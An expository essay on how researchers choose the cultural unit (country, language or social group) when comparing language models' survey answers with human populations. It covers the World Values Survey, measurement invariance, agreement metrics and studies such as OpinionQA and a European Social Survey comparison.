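# Choosing the unit of culture when measuring the values of language models

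## What it means to compare a model's values with a population's

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people consult them on matters about which societies disagree, such as the care of ageing parents and the ethics of minor fraud against the state. Social scientists have used questionnaires to measure such attitudes for decades. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to language models and reported whose answers the models come closest to, usually those of Americans, Westerners or English speakers. Researchers must first choose which human groups to compare the model with, and a different choice can give a different result.

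The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey that began in 1981, asks respondents whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on culture in language models, reproduces an earlier team's version of this question for a model. That prompt asks whether people in a named country believe that such a claim is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. So the human respondent gives her own opinion, while the model has to predict the opinion of a country. To measure the model's own tendency, a researcher must ask the question directly, without naming a country. The answer a model gives with no country, culture or persona in the prompt is its default answer. Cultural prompting means naming a country or culture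 whose views the model should give, or telling the model that its user comes from there. It tests whether the model can adapt to a group on request.

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model the direct question a hundred times, and it picks "never justifiable" every time. In country A, 80 percent of respondents chose "never", 18 percent the middle option and 2 percent "always". In country B, the shares were 55, 40 and 5 percent. The model resembles both countries equally if the researcher compares only the most common answers, but it is closer to A if she compares the whole spread of answers. She then learns that B contains two language communities of equal size, and that 85 percent of one chose "never", compared with 25 percent of the other. The first community is now the model's nearest population (the group whose answers are closest to its own), and country A is second. The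 ranking changed because the researcher changed the cultural unit, which is the human grouping whose answers serve as the standard, while all the answers stayed the same.

Before researchers can say which group a model resembles, they have to choose whose opinion the prompt asks for, which language to ask in, which groups to compare the model with, and which respondents represent each group (the reference population). They also have to choose an agreement score, a number for how close two sets of answers are, which many papers call "alignment".

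### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers train a model in two rounds, and both can leave a mark on its answer about benefits. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that gives psychological tests to models, describe the process. The first round, pretraining, runs the model over books, articles and websites on the scale of the internet. The model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far:

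$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the second round, called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and behave as they intend. They use a smaller set of examples that people wrote or annotated, people's ratings of the model's outputs, or written principles.

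Text about welfare fraud includes newspaper columns, statutes, sermons and forum posts by people who committed it. After pretraining, a model can continue any of these with similar text. Post-training then makes some continuations much more likely than others. Most studies test models that have gone through both stages, because the public uses those. When such a model gives an answer that sounds American, the cause may be American web pages, the judgments of the people who rated its outputs, or a company's guidelines, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

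A model's answer also depends on how the software around it chooses text. At each step, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software uses them to pick one. If it always picks the most probable token, which Ye and colleagues call greedy decoding, every run gives the same answer. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how varied the draws are. The hundred identical answers in the example could therefore come from a model that put 99 percent of its probability on "never" or, under greedy decoding, from one that put only 51 percent there. A study that reports a single answer per question can't distinguish these cases. Even if a researcher recovers the full probabilities, they describe one program's output, whereas the percentages from country A describe disagreement among people.

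### What the human surveys measure

Comparisons between models and populations repeatedly draw on four instruments for their human data. The World Values Survey covers adults' views on religion, family, work, politics and other areas of life, and researchers can examine the answers to each question separately. It shares many questions with the European Values Study. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German archive for social-science data, combines the two surveys and contains answers from 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories.

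For that period, the World Values Survey called for an effective sample of 1,200 adults in any country with more than 2 million people and 1,000 in smaller ones. A country of three million therefore needed as many respondents as a country of a billion. If sampled in proportion, a minority making up 5 percent of the population would supply about 60 of the 1,200. This design makes the country the easiest unit to use, whether or not it is the right one. Researchers who want to compare language communities or ethnic groups have to use subsets of samples drawn to represent nations.

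The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these answers into a map. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion is in a society. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to tolerance and participation. Each society is a single point, and neighbouring points form zones such as Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. In a factor analysis of ten indicators (a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many questions), the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. This figure is based on national averages, so it doesn't show how much people within the same country differ.

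The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede also set out to compare nations. His questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, yields scores on six dimensions. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) lists them as power distance (roughly, how readily people accept unequal power), individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz worked from the individual instead. His Portrait Values Questionnaire scores a person on ten values in four families: openness to change (hedonism, self-direction and stimulation), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence).

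A model could score close to Sweden on the Inglehart-Welzel map and close to a quite different country on Hofstede's dimensions without contradiction, because the two instruments cover different topics and reduce the answers to scores differently. Saying that the model has "Swedish values" would mean only that its score is close to Sweden's on one instrument.

Another common label in this literature, WEIRD, comes from psychology. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined it in 2010 for societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Most participants in psychological experiments come from these societies, which hold a small share of the world's people. *Which Humans?*, a working paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, applied the term to language models. WEIRD describes the societies that samples come from, and nobody has surveyed "the WEIRD population"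 as such. A researcher who calls a model's answers WEIRD therefore still has to choose which countries to count as WEIRD and explain how she combined them.

### Resemblance, origin and target

Comparing a model's answers with survey results can lead to three different claims, which are easy to confuse. One is a resemblance claim, that the model's default answers are close to those of some group. Yan Tao and colleagues made such a claim in 2024. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) summarizes their work as finding that all the major models showed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

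An origin claim is about whose text and whose judgments made the model. In principle, a developer could check it against training records without questioning the model. Models often resemble the population they originate from, but they don't always. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which compares a Chinese and an American model, cites studies in which Chinese models scored higher on collectivism and American ones on individualism. It also cites more recent evidence that even models from Chinese developers may have values closer to American ones. If that evidence holds up, the label "Chinese model", though correct about the developer's location, is a poor guide to the model's answers.

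A target claim is about whose values a model should reflect, or should at least be able to represent, for given users. The model's outputs cannot settle this, because it depends on who uses the system, what they use it for, and a judgment about what they are owed. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the simple target that a model asked a cultural question in Bengali should give an answer faithful to Bengali culture, without falling back on an American norm. The paper adopts the working assumption that language can stand in for culture, while conceding that it is a noisy proxy.

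Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, define the target more carefully. They want a model's responses, across many culturally sensitive situations, to match the distribution of judgments within a chosen community. Unlike an average, a distribution can represent disagreement. To find people who could speak for such communities, they recruited more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened them on a combination of nationality, ethnicity, residence, primary language, family background and self-reported identity, reasoning that no single attribute establishes cultural affiliation. Within Singapore they also distinguished ethnic groups. This approach is expensive and covers four countries, while the World Values Survey covers dozens, but it shows that setting a community's judgments as the target for a model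 takes much more than a row in an existing dataset.

Return to the question about benefits, and imagine that a woman in Kolkata types it in Bengali to a chatbot from a Californian company.

- For a resemblance claim, the researcher needs every population that might be nearest. Countries will do as a first unit, because survey samples come by country, and the list should include Sweden and the United States as well as India and Bangladesh. Leaving a country out guarantees that the model will not turn out to resemble it.
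- For an origin claim, the relevant people are those who wrote the Bengali text in the training data, those who wrote the far larger amount of English text, and those who rated the model's outputs. They form a set of authors and a workforce. No values survey has sampled them, and "India" describes them badly.
- For a target claim, the relevant people are those whose judgments the woman would recognize as her community's. India as a whole is too wide, since most Indians do not speak Bengali. All Bengali speakers may be the wrong group too, since most of them live in Bangladesh. Bengali speakers in West Bengal might do, or a religious or social group among them.

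The reply "never justifiable" could be closest to the Swedish sample's answers, come mostly from English text and American raters, and still suit the woman in Kolkata well.

Confusing these claims leads to bad inferences. Finding that a model's answers are closest to those of the United States does not show that American data caused the match, since other training material could produce the same answers. Similarly, a default close to Protestant Europe does not show that the model fails people elsewhere. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that the common method of comparing default answers with each country's survey results can expose a bias in the default, but cannot prove that a model is incapable of a culturally informed answer when properly prompted. Tao and colleagues' results, also reported in the 2025 summary, partly support this. Cultural prompting brought later models such as GPT-4o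 closer to the survey answers of 71 to 81 percent of countries, but brought no improvement for the rest, and users who don't mention their country still get the default.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Most researchers have chosen their unit of culture by convenience. Adilazuarda and colleagues read 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that none of them explicitly defined "culture", so their datasets defined it implicitly. A paper that compares answers from Indonesia and the United States uses region as its stand-in for culture, and one that compares prompts in Arabic and English uses language. By their count, 37 of the 90 papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. They do not say whether the 17 are also counted in the 37 and the 35, so the number of papers that used at least one of the two is either 55 or 89, a majority in both cases. Religion, ethnicity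 and education appear in fewer papers. Caste hardly appears at all, which Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute to the influence of Western debates about diversity on which traits researchers think to study.

In the practice they describe, a team typically builds a dataset for one region or language and compares a model's performance on it with performance for a dominant culture (Western or American) or for English. They call this "sociologically problematic" because the West contains as many different cultural groups and practices as anywhere else. They also call it practically useful because it is meant to demonstrate and measure how poorly models represent non-Western practices, and a crude contrast is enough for that.

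That defence is sound, but researchers tend to apply it too broadly. If a model knows far fewer facts about Indonesian food than about American food, the gap is real however varied Americans are. But saying that the model's values "are Western" makes the West the finding rather than a convenient baseline, so disagreement among Westerners affects whether the finding means anything.

Later reviews do not show the field moving to other units. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Researchers defined cultures by nationality in 36 percent of the papers. In about 37 percent, they questioned their own proxy for culture, and in 28 percent they said specifically that it was too coarse to capture variation within a group. Zhou and colleagues see little progress on this problem, which they attribute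 more to the lack of a theory of culture than to a shortage of data.

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) recorded the main stand-in for culture in each of 378 papers. Language accounted for 72.8 percent, geography for 22.2 percent and everything else for 5 percent. The count is not directly comparable with the near-even split of 2024, so it does not establish a swing towards language. *CultureMINE* included work on translation, images and dialect, where language is the obvious unit, and left out papers that only tested existing models on existing datasets, as many comparisons of models with the World Values Survey do. It also assigned each paper one main stand-in, whereas the earlier review had a category for papers that used both language and geography. The comparison still holds for the small share of papers that drew cultural boundaries in some other way.

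Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether country or language is the more common stand-in for culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) names country borders as the most popular boundary in language-technology research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) names language, at least in multilingual work, and gives a good reason: every prompt is in some language, whereas a user's health system, local guidelines and beliefs enter only if somebody states them. The same paper also shows that language can be too broad a category, since a doctor in Spain, a health worker in a Mexican village and a patient in Argentina may all ask a medical question in Spanish. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) offers a fair summary of current opinion. It accepts such stand-ins as unavoidable to some extent and recommends treating each as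 a "partial window".

### Whether a model belongs to any population

Comparing a model's values with a population's assumes that the model has something like values. Unlike a Dane, who grew up somewhere and belongs to a population, a model learned from text by a vast number of people and can write in the manner of most of them. For this reason, Kovač and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model be seen as "a superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with values of its own. On their view, every prompt calls up some perspective, and no neutral prompt would reveal the model's real values.

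As evidence, they gave Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 while varying irrelevant context. In one experiment, they put a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke before the question. In another, they rewrote the question as a chat message, a configuration file, LaTeX, or Python or C++ code. In a third, they began with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a musical genre, such as jazz or gospel. They repeated every test with 50 different orderings of the answer options, so that the order could not explain the results. Both the conversation topic and the question format shifted the scores on all ten of Schwartz's values and all six of Hofstede's dimensions. The music paragraphs shifted all of Schwartz's values except power, and all of Hofstede's dimensions except power distance and masculinity. The model scored higher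 on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar.

We would not expect reading about reggae to change a Dane's values. The experiment shows that the shifts in the model's values are statistically reliable and, by Kovač and colleagues' comparison, larger than the changes people undergo over years of life. But it does not compare the shifts with the distance between countries, which a cultural comparison requires. If a paragraph about gospel moves a model by a tenth of the distance between Denmark and Japan, the model's nearest population will usually stay the same, but if it moves the model by the whole distance, labeling the model with its nearest population is useless. The model in the main tests is also more than three years old.

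Later papers still raise this worry, though. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) summarizes analyses of free-form answers in which models' cultural signals appear weak, context-dependent and inconsistent with one another. According to *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), agreement scores change with the question format, and existing studies measure only whether a model's average matches a group's average. A model could pass such a test by giving the same stereotyped answer for every member of the group. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* goes furthest, asking whether models have a "machine culture" unlike any human one, in which changing the language switches the model from one mode of response to another.

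The best reply keeps the comparison but drops any claim that a model has a culture. Ye and colleagues take this approach to psychological tests in general. They use "a model's values" to mean systematic patterns in its responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them. They also leave open whether a trait such as conformity means the same thing in a model as in a person. The question about benefits still has a useful answer on these terms. Millions of people ask chatbots for advice without mentioning where they live, and they receive some answers far more often than others. Whether those answers match what people in Denmark or in Bangladesh would say is a factual question, and it affects users whether or not anything inside the model counts as a value. The 2026 summary of free-form answers lends this reply some support, since it describes the inconsistent models as often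 falling back on dominant norms, a tendency that a comparison of default answers can detect.

This reply works only if "default" means something stable. A researcher who accepts it should vary the format, the order of the options and the surrounding text, and check that the nearest population stays the same. If it is Denmark in a chat window and Japan in a LaTeX file, the model has no default worth labelling on that question, and she should report the instability. She can leave the country, the culture and the persona out of a prompt, but she has to write it in some language, and Kovač and colleagues cite earlier work in which that choice alone altered the cultural values a model expressed.

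## Testing whether a country is a suitable unit

Researchers usually compare models with countries because the big surveys sample by country, but there are better reasons to do so. People in one country mostly attend the same kind of school, obey the same laws and follow the same news, and these influences may make their values more alike. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, give the examples of North and South Korea, and of Nogales, a town divided by the US-Mexico border. Governments also make policy for whole countries, so an education ministry considering a chatbot for its schools needs to know how the chatbot's answers compare with those of the country's citizens.

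A country can have good survey data and a common school system while its citizens disagree about almost everything. If Danes differ from one another nearly as much as they differ from the Japanese, a researcher who learns that a model resembles Danes still knows little about whether any particular Dane would agree with it. Before using countries as the unit, researchers should check how much of the variation in answers is between countries rather than within them.

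### How much of the variation lies between countries

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. The variance in a pool of people from several countries has two parts: the distance of each country's mean from the overall mean, and the distance of each person from the mean of her own country. The between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

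Suppose people in two countries of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale. The countries' means are 4 and 6, and the standard deviation in each is 2. Each country's mean is 1 away from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. The variance within countries is 2², or 4. The between-country share of the total variance is therefore 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

That is a large share by the standards of survey research. Palikot and colleagues treat anything above 15 percent as high. They calculated the share for 243 questions that 87,882 people in 59 countries answered in the latest World Values Survey. The average for each topic ranged from 9 percent for science and technology to 31 percent for sexuality. Even on the topics where countries differed most, answers varied more within countries than between them.

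With a 20 percent share, the two countries' answers still overlap a lot. If we draw one person at random from each country, the difference between their answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. If answers follow a normal distribution, the person from the lower-scoring country gives the higher answer about 24 percent of the time.

Suppose a model's default answer in this example is 6. It matches the higher-scoring country's average exactly and is two points from the other country's average. But if we again pick one person from each country, the person from the lower-scoring country is closer to the model in about 36 percent of pairs. It is true that the model resembles the higher-scoring country, but a reader who takes this to mean that people there agree with the model and people in the lower-scoring country don't will often be wrong.

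### The dispute over nations

Social scientists were arguing about whether nations are cultural units long before researchers gave questionnaires to language models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) brought the argument into research on language models with a study from Ghent University, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*.

*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) gives reasons to doubt that a country is a suitable unit. It uses three datasets that measure values in different ways: Schwartz's older value survey (41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries), his Portrait Values Questionnaire (42,359 people in 19 European countries) and the World Values Survey (84,887 people in 62 countries). In all three, there was more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected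 with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Most of the variation was between individuals within a country, and Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values.

If a culture is a system of shared meanings, then its members should agree with one another and differ from outsiders. Cultural consensus theory, a method for finding out whether a group shares one set of answers, has a similar requirement. Only conformity values came close to this standard. Fischer and Schwartz also checked two ways in which the surveys might have hidden real differences, but neither explained the results. The first was that people may judge themselves against their neighbours, so that a Swede and a Nigerian who both call themselves "fairly traditional" mean different things. The second was that people may use the answer scale in different styles.

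In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) instead defended the country as a unit of culture. They argued that culture is collective by definition, so looking for it in differences between individuals is a mistake. Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, a summary on the World Values Survey's website, compares a national culture to a gravitational field that holds people in orbit around a central tendency. The main evidence from Akaliyski and colleagues is that when they averaged individual answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the variation among the averages. Groups within each of five large countries also clustered by nation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained a negligible amount beyond what nations did.

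The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, as the two-country example shows. If we average the answers of a hundred random people from each of many towns, individual differences mostly cancel out, and the variance of the town averages around their country's mean is only 4/100, or 0.04. The variance between countries is still 1, so the between-country share is 1/1.04, or 96 percent, compared with 20 percent when we analyze the same people as individuals.

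Part of the "miracle of aggregation", as Akaliyski and colleagues call it, is therefore arithmetic. But the example assumes that towns in the same country differ only by chance, and a real university city and farming village could differ by more than that. If town averages within a country had a standard deviation of 1, the country's share of the variation among towns would drop from 96 percent to about 49 percent. So the finding that countries account for most of this variation is evidence that towns in one country resemble one another, but not that the people in them do.

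The finding about ethnic, linguistic and religious groups is more of a challenge to replacing countries with smaller units, but it relies on explained variance, which gives little weight to small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 5 percent of a country and its average answer is two points from the majority's, the same as the gap between the two countries in the example. If people within each group vary as before, the difference between minority and majority accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in that country. A statistician could fairly call the group negligible, but a model that resembled the majority could still give answers far from the minority's.

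*Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) treats comparing societies and comparing individual minds across cultures as separate traditions with different principles and goals. All four members of the "Nationology" team contributed to the paper, so it isn't neutral, but the distinction is useful. Variation among Swedes doesn't matter much to a claim that a model's default is close to the average answer in Sweden, provided the sample is large enough to estimate that average accurately. But it matters a great deal to a claim about how the model will strike its Swedish users, because people use chatbots individually.

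### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

So far we have assumed that a difference in answers is a difference in values. Survey researchers test this assumption under the name of measurement invariance. They usually start from an equation for the answer $x$ that person $i$ in country $c$ gives to question $j$:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is how strongly the person holds the value, which can't be observed directly. The loading $\lambda_{jc}$ is how much the answer changes as $\eta_i$ increases by one unit. The intercept $\tau_{jc}$ is the expected answer when $\eta_i$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer.

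As *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* explains, there are three levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same questions belong to the same values in every country.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal as well, so a researcher can compare relationships, such as whether educated people care less about tradition in both countries.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are also equal, and only then can she safely compare averages.

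One of the ten indicators behind the Inglehart-Welzel map is whether the respondent has signed a petition or would sign one. Signing may well reflect self-expression values in a country where petitions are routine, but it may mostly reflect courage where the police keep lists of those who sign, and the loading will differ. Translation can also make the intercepts differ. Suppose half of the two-point gap in our example exists because one language has a harsher phrase for "never justifiable". The real means would then be one point apart, and the between-country share would fall from 20 percent to about 6.

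The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey's value scales in 2016. According to Wightman and colleagues' summary, the scales lacked configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This is more serious than unequal intercepts, because it means the questions may not measure the same values in different places. Slides by LCSR (2015), a Russian laboratory for comparative social research, list an earlier finding that both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map were non-invariant across countries.

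This objection affects the previous section's result that major models are close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on that map. Many of those countries are advanced post-industrial democracies. The objection therefore applies less to a claim that a model is closer to Sweden than to the United States than it does to the claim people usually care about, that the model is closer to Sweden than to Pakistan.

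*Measurement Invariance*, a guide to the technique, cites a 2016 reply in which Welzel and Inglehart argued that national averages can be valid even if answers to the questions don't correlate among individuals, as long as the averages correlate with other features of the society, such as its institutions. This is a reasonable defence of using the map to compare societies, but a weaker one for comparing them with a language model. A model has no institutions to check the score against, so the researcher must place it on the scale using its answers alone.

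Schwartz's questionnaire does better, though not perfectly. Cieciuch and Davidov tested the full 40-item version on 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. All ten values had metric invariance, and all except stimulation had partial scalar invariance, meaning that some of the intercepts were equal. The European Social Survey uses a shorter, 21-item version. According to *Measurement Invariance*, earlier tests of this version showed that averages may not be comparable across all countries.

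Researchers have responded by loosening the requirement of exact invariance. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* analyses the answers of 274,447 people in 15 countries with a method that tolerates small differences between countries. In *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) compared the exact and approximate tests on one of Schwartz's values, and noted that researchers had come to regard exact invariance across so many groups as unrealistic. Comparing national averages without testing for invariance at all is common practice, according to *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes*, which covers 59 countries.

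### Ten models and thirty European countries

In August 2026, Wightman and colleagues asked how much a person's agreement with language models has to do with their country, compared with their income, education, religion and other characteristics. They used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the World Values Survey, partly because its questions and published results are probably in the models' training data.

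Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions on values and opinions. Three of these came in three wordings each, making 53 prompts in total. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Mistral Medium 3.5 counts as two of the ten because it was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. The researchers gave each model every prompt 20 times in English, with default settings and no persona, and used its most frequent answer. They then dropped eight prompts that at least one model had refused all 20 times, including one on the respondent's left-right political position.

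They calculated an agreement score for every pair of person $p$ and model $m$ on each question $q$:

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{|R_q|}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two answers, and $R_q$ is the number of answer options. If a respondent chooses 3 on a six-option question and the model chooses 5, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each pairing of a person with a model. For each country or social group, Wightman and colleagues calculated how far its mean score was above or below the model's mean for all respondents, then averaged this deviation over the ten models.

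Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. The gap between them was 0.0896, wider than the gap between any two groups the researchers formed from a single social characteristic. On a six-option question, this means the average Bulgarian's answer was about half an option further from the model's than the average Swede's.

| Groups compared | Gap in mean agreement score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
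| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

Protestants, women and people comfortable on their income scored higher. Eastern Orthodox respondents and Muslims scored near the bottom, and religious people in general agreed with the models less than non-religious people did. Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. Wightman and colleagues suspect that the questions on gender equality and gay rights explain much of the religious gap, since most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favour of equal rights.

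The agreement scores are less reliable than the differences between countries and groups. Mean agreement ranged from 0.581 for the lowest-scoring models to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference that may partly reflect a tendency to answer near the middle of the scale. Some models' answers also varied between runs. When the researchers resampled the 20 answers, DeepSeek V4's most frequent answer changed at least once on 23 of the remaining 45 prompts. The deviations of countries and groups nevertheless stayed stable, so comparisons are safer than exact figures. The claim that Swedes agree with these models more than Bulgarians do is better supported than any exact figure for a Swede's agreement with GPT-5.5.

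The gap also depends on measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite tests by Alemán and Woods, and tests on the European Social Survey, as evidence that their concepts are stable enough across these countries. I would put less weight on those tests than they do. The agreement score uses the level of each answer, so unequal intercepts directly affect it, and the tests on the European Social Survey give better support for equal loadings than for equal intercepts. Alemán and Woods's exception for advanced post-industrial democracies also may not cover Bulgaria, Serbia or Ukraine.

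### Country, social composition and agreement

Sweden and Bulgaria differ in their incomes, education and religion, all of which go along with agreement. Perhaps the gap between the countries is only a gap between different mixes of people. To find out, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to resemble the mix in all thirty countries together. They multiplied each respondent's survey weight by

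$$\frac{1}{P(\text{country} \mid \text{characteristics})}$$

The denominator is the estimated probability that someone with those characteristics lives in that country. That probability is low for a Protestant in Bulgaria, so she counts for more than an Orthodox Bulgarian.

Reweighting barely moved the national averages, although it should have pulled them together if social composition explained the differences between countries. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The largest drop was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143. For six of the ten models, the change was indistinguishable from zero.

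This is good evidence that country matters beyond the characteristics in the survey, although the reweighted samples still differed somewhat in religious denomination, which had the widest gap of any social characteristic. Bulgaria has few Protestants to give extra weight to, so reweighting could not fully remove this difference.

Wightman and colleagues also predicted each person's agreement score and measured how much of the variance their predictions explained among people not used to fit them. Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (for Claude Opus 4.6), with the other models between 15 and 22 percent. This was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and the characteristics combined explained much more than either alone, from 27.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

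Country explains up to 27.8 percent of the variation in Europeans' agreement with a model, which is different from the variation in their values. The percentage for agreement also depends on the model's answer. In the earlier example of two countries with means of 4 and 6, country explained 20 percent of the variation in answers. If the model answers 5, people in both countries are equally far from it on average, and country explains none of the variation in agreement. If the model's answer is higher than everyone's, country explains 20 percent of the variation in agreement, even though people's answers haven't changed.

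Averaging over questions also changes the share that country explains. A person's agreement with the model on one question is partly luck, which tends to cancel out over dozens of questions. If the people of one country are closer to the model on most questions, country will explain more of the average score than of the typical single answer. For both reasons, the Ghent percentages can't settle the dispute between Fischer and Schwartz on one side and Akaliyski and colleagues on the other, or be compared with the between-country shares that Palikot and colleagues calculated.

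The percentages also depend on what counts as a value. Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only Schwartz's 21 items. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country then explained a much smaller share, both in absolute terms and relative to social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained much more than social characteristics did.

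The content of the items may explain this. Schwartz's items describe an imaginary person in general terms, such as someone to whom loyalty to friends is important, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The other questions are about topics such as adoption by gay couples, trust in the European Parliament, and climate policy. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these may mainly reflect a country's political climate and media, which its citizens share whatever their income or age. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people broadly agree on abstract values. A Pole and a Dane, for example, may both care about treating people equally but disagree about whether that includes letting gay couples adopt.

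Wightman and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly. A shorter questionnaire could lower the share by itself, because chance variation averages out less over 21 items. But it should lower the share for social characteristics too, so it doesn't explain why country's share fell relative to theirs. Another possibility is that national averages on the abstract items lie on both sides of the model's answers, so real differences in values have little effect on agreement with the model.

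Wightman and colleagues conclude that social characteristics cannot replace country in this kind of research and that both belong in it. They also compared a statistical model that adds the effects of country and social characteristics together with one that lets these effects depend on one another. The more flexible model predicted agreement only moderately better. Within Europe, being poor or devout therefore seems to lower a person's agreement with the language models by a similar amount in most countries, so a researcher can estimate the effects of country and social group without a large sample for every combination of the two.

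## Using social groups and cultural communities as units

A national average is the right standard for a claim about a nation, but many claims are about groups that are smaller than a country or that cross borders. A hospital in Singapore that wants a chatbot to discuss end-of-life care needs to know how the chatbot's answers compare with the views of Buddhists, Muslims and Christians there, and of older patients in particular. A charity that works with Kurdish families in Turkey, Iraq and Germany has no national sample to use.

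A social group or cultural community is a good unit only if its members differ from their neighbours on the subject being studied and agree with one another enough for one set of answers to represent them. The survey also has to include enough of them. Researchers can check all three conditions before questioning a model.

### Groups within one country

An early comparison of this kind stayed inside the United States. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 opinion polls by Pew Research and worked out how 60 groups had answered them, including Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 and over. They called the dataset OpinionQA and tried it on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they read off the probability that a model gave to each option and compared this distribution with the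 group's. With $N$ options, the agreement score is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Here $W$ is the average distance, counted in options, that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

On most topics, the models' default answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Models post-trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models poorly represented the views of some large groups, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

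The scores also show that naming a model's nearest group isn't enough, because another model may be even closer to that group. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through post-training, was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683). But davinci, which had only been pretrained, was closer to both groups than text-davinci-003 was, scoring 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives.

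This is probably because text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it assigned a probability above 99 percent to approving of Joe Biden. Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options. A model that always picks the group's most popular option scores 0.67, while a model that spreads its probability evenly, and so expresses no opinion, scores 0.83. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers differ from the group's views or that they match the group's main view too uniformly.

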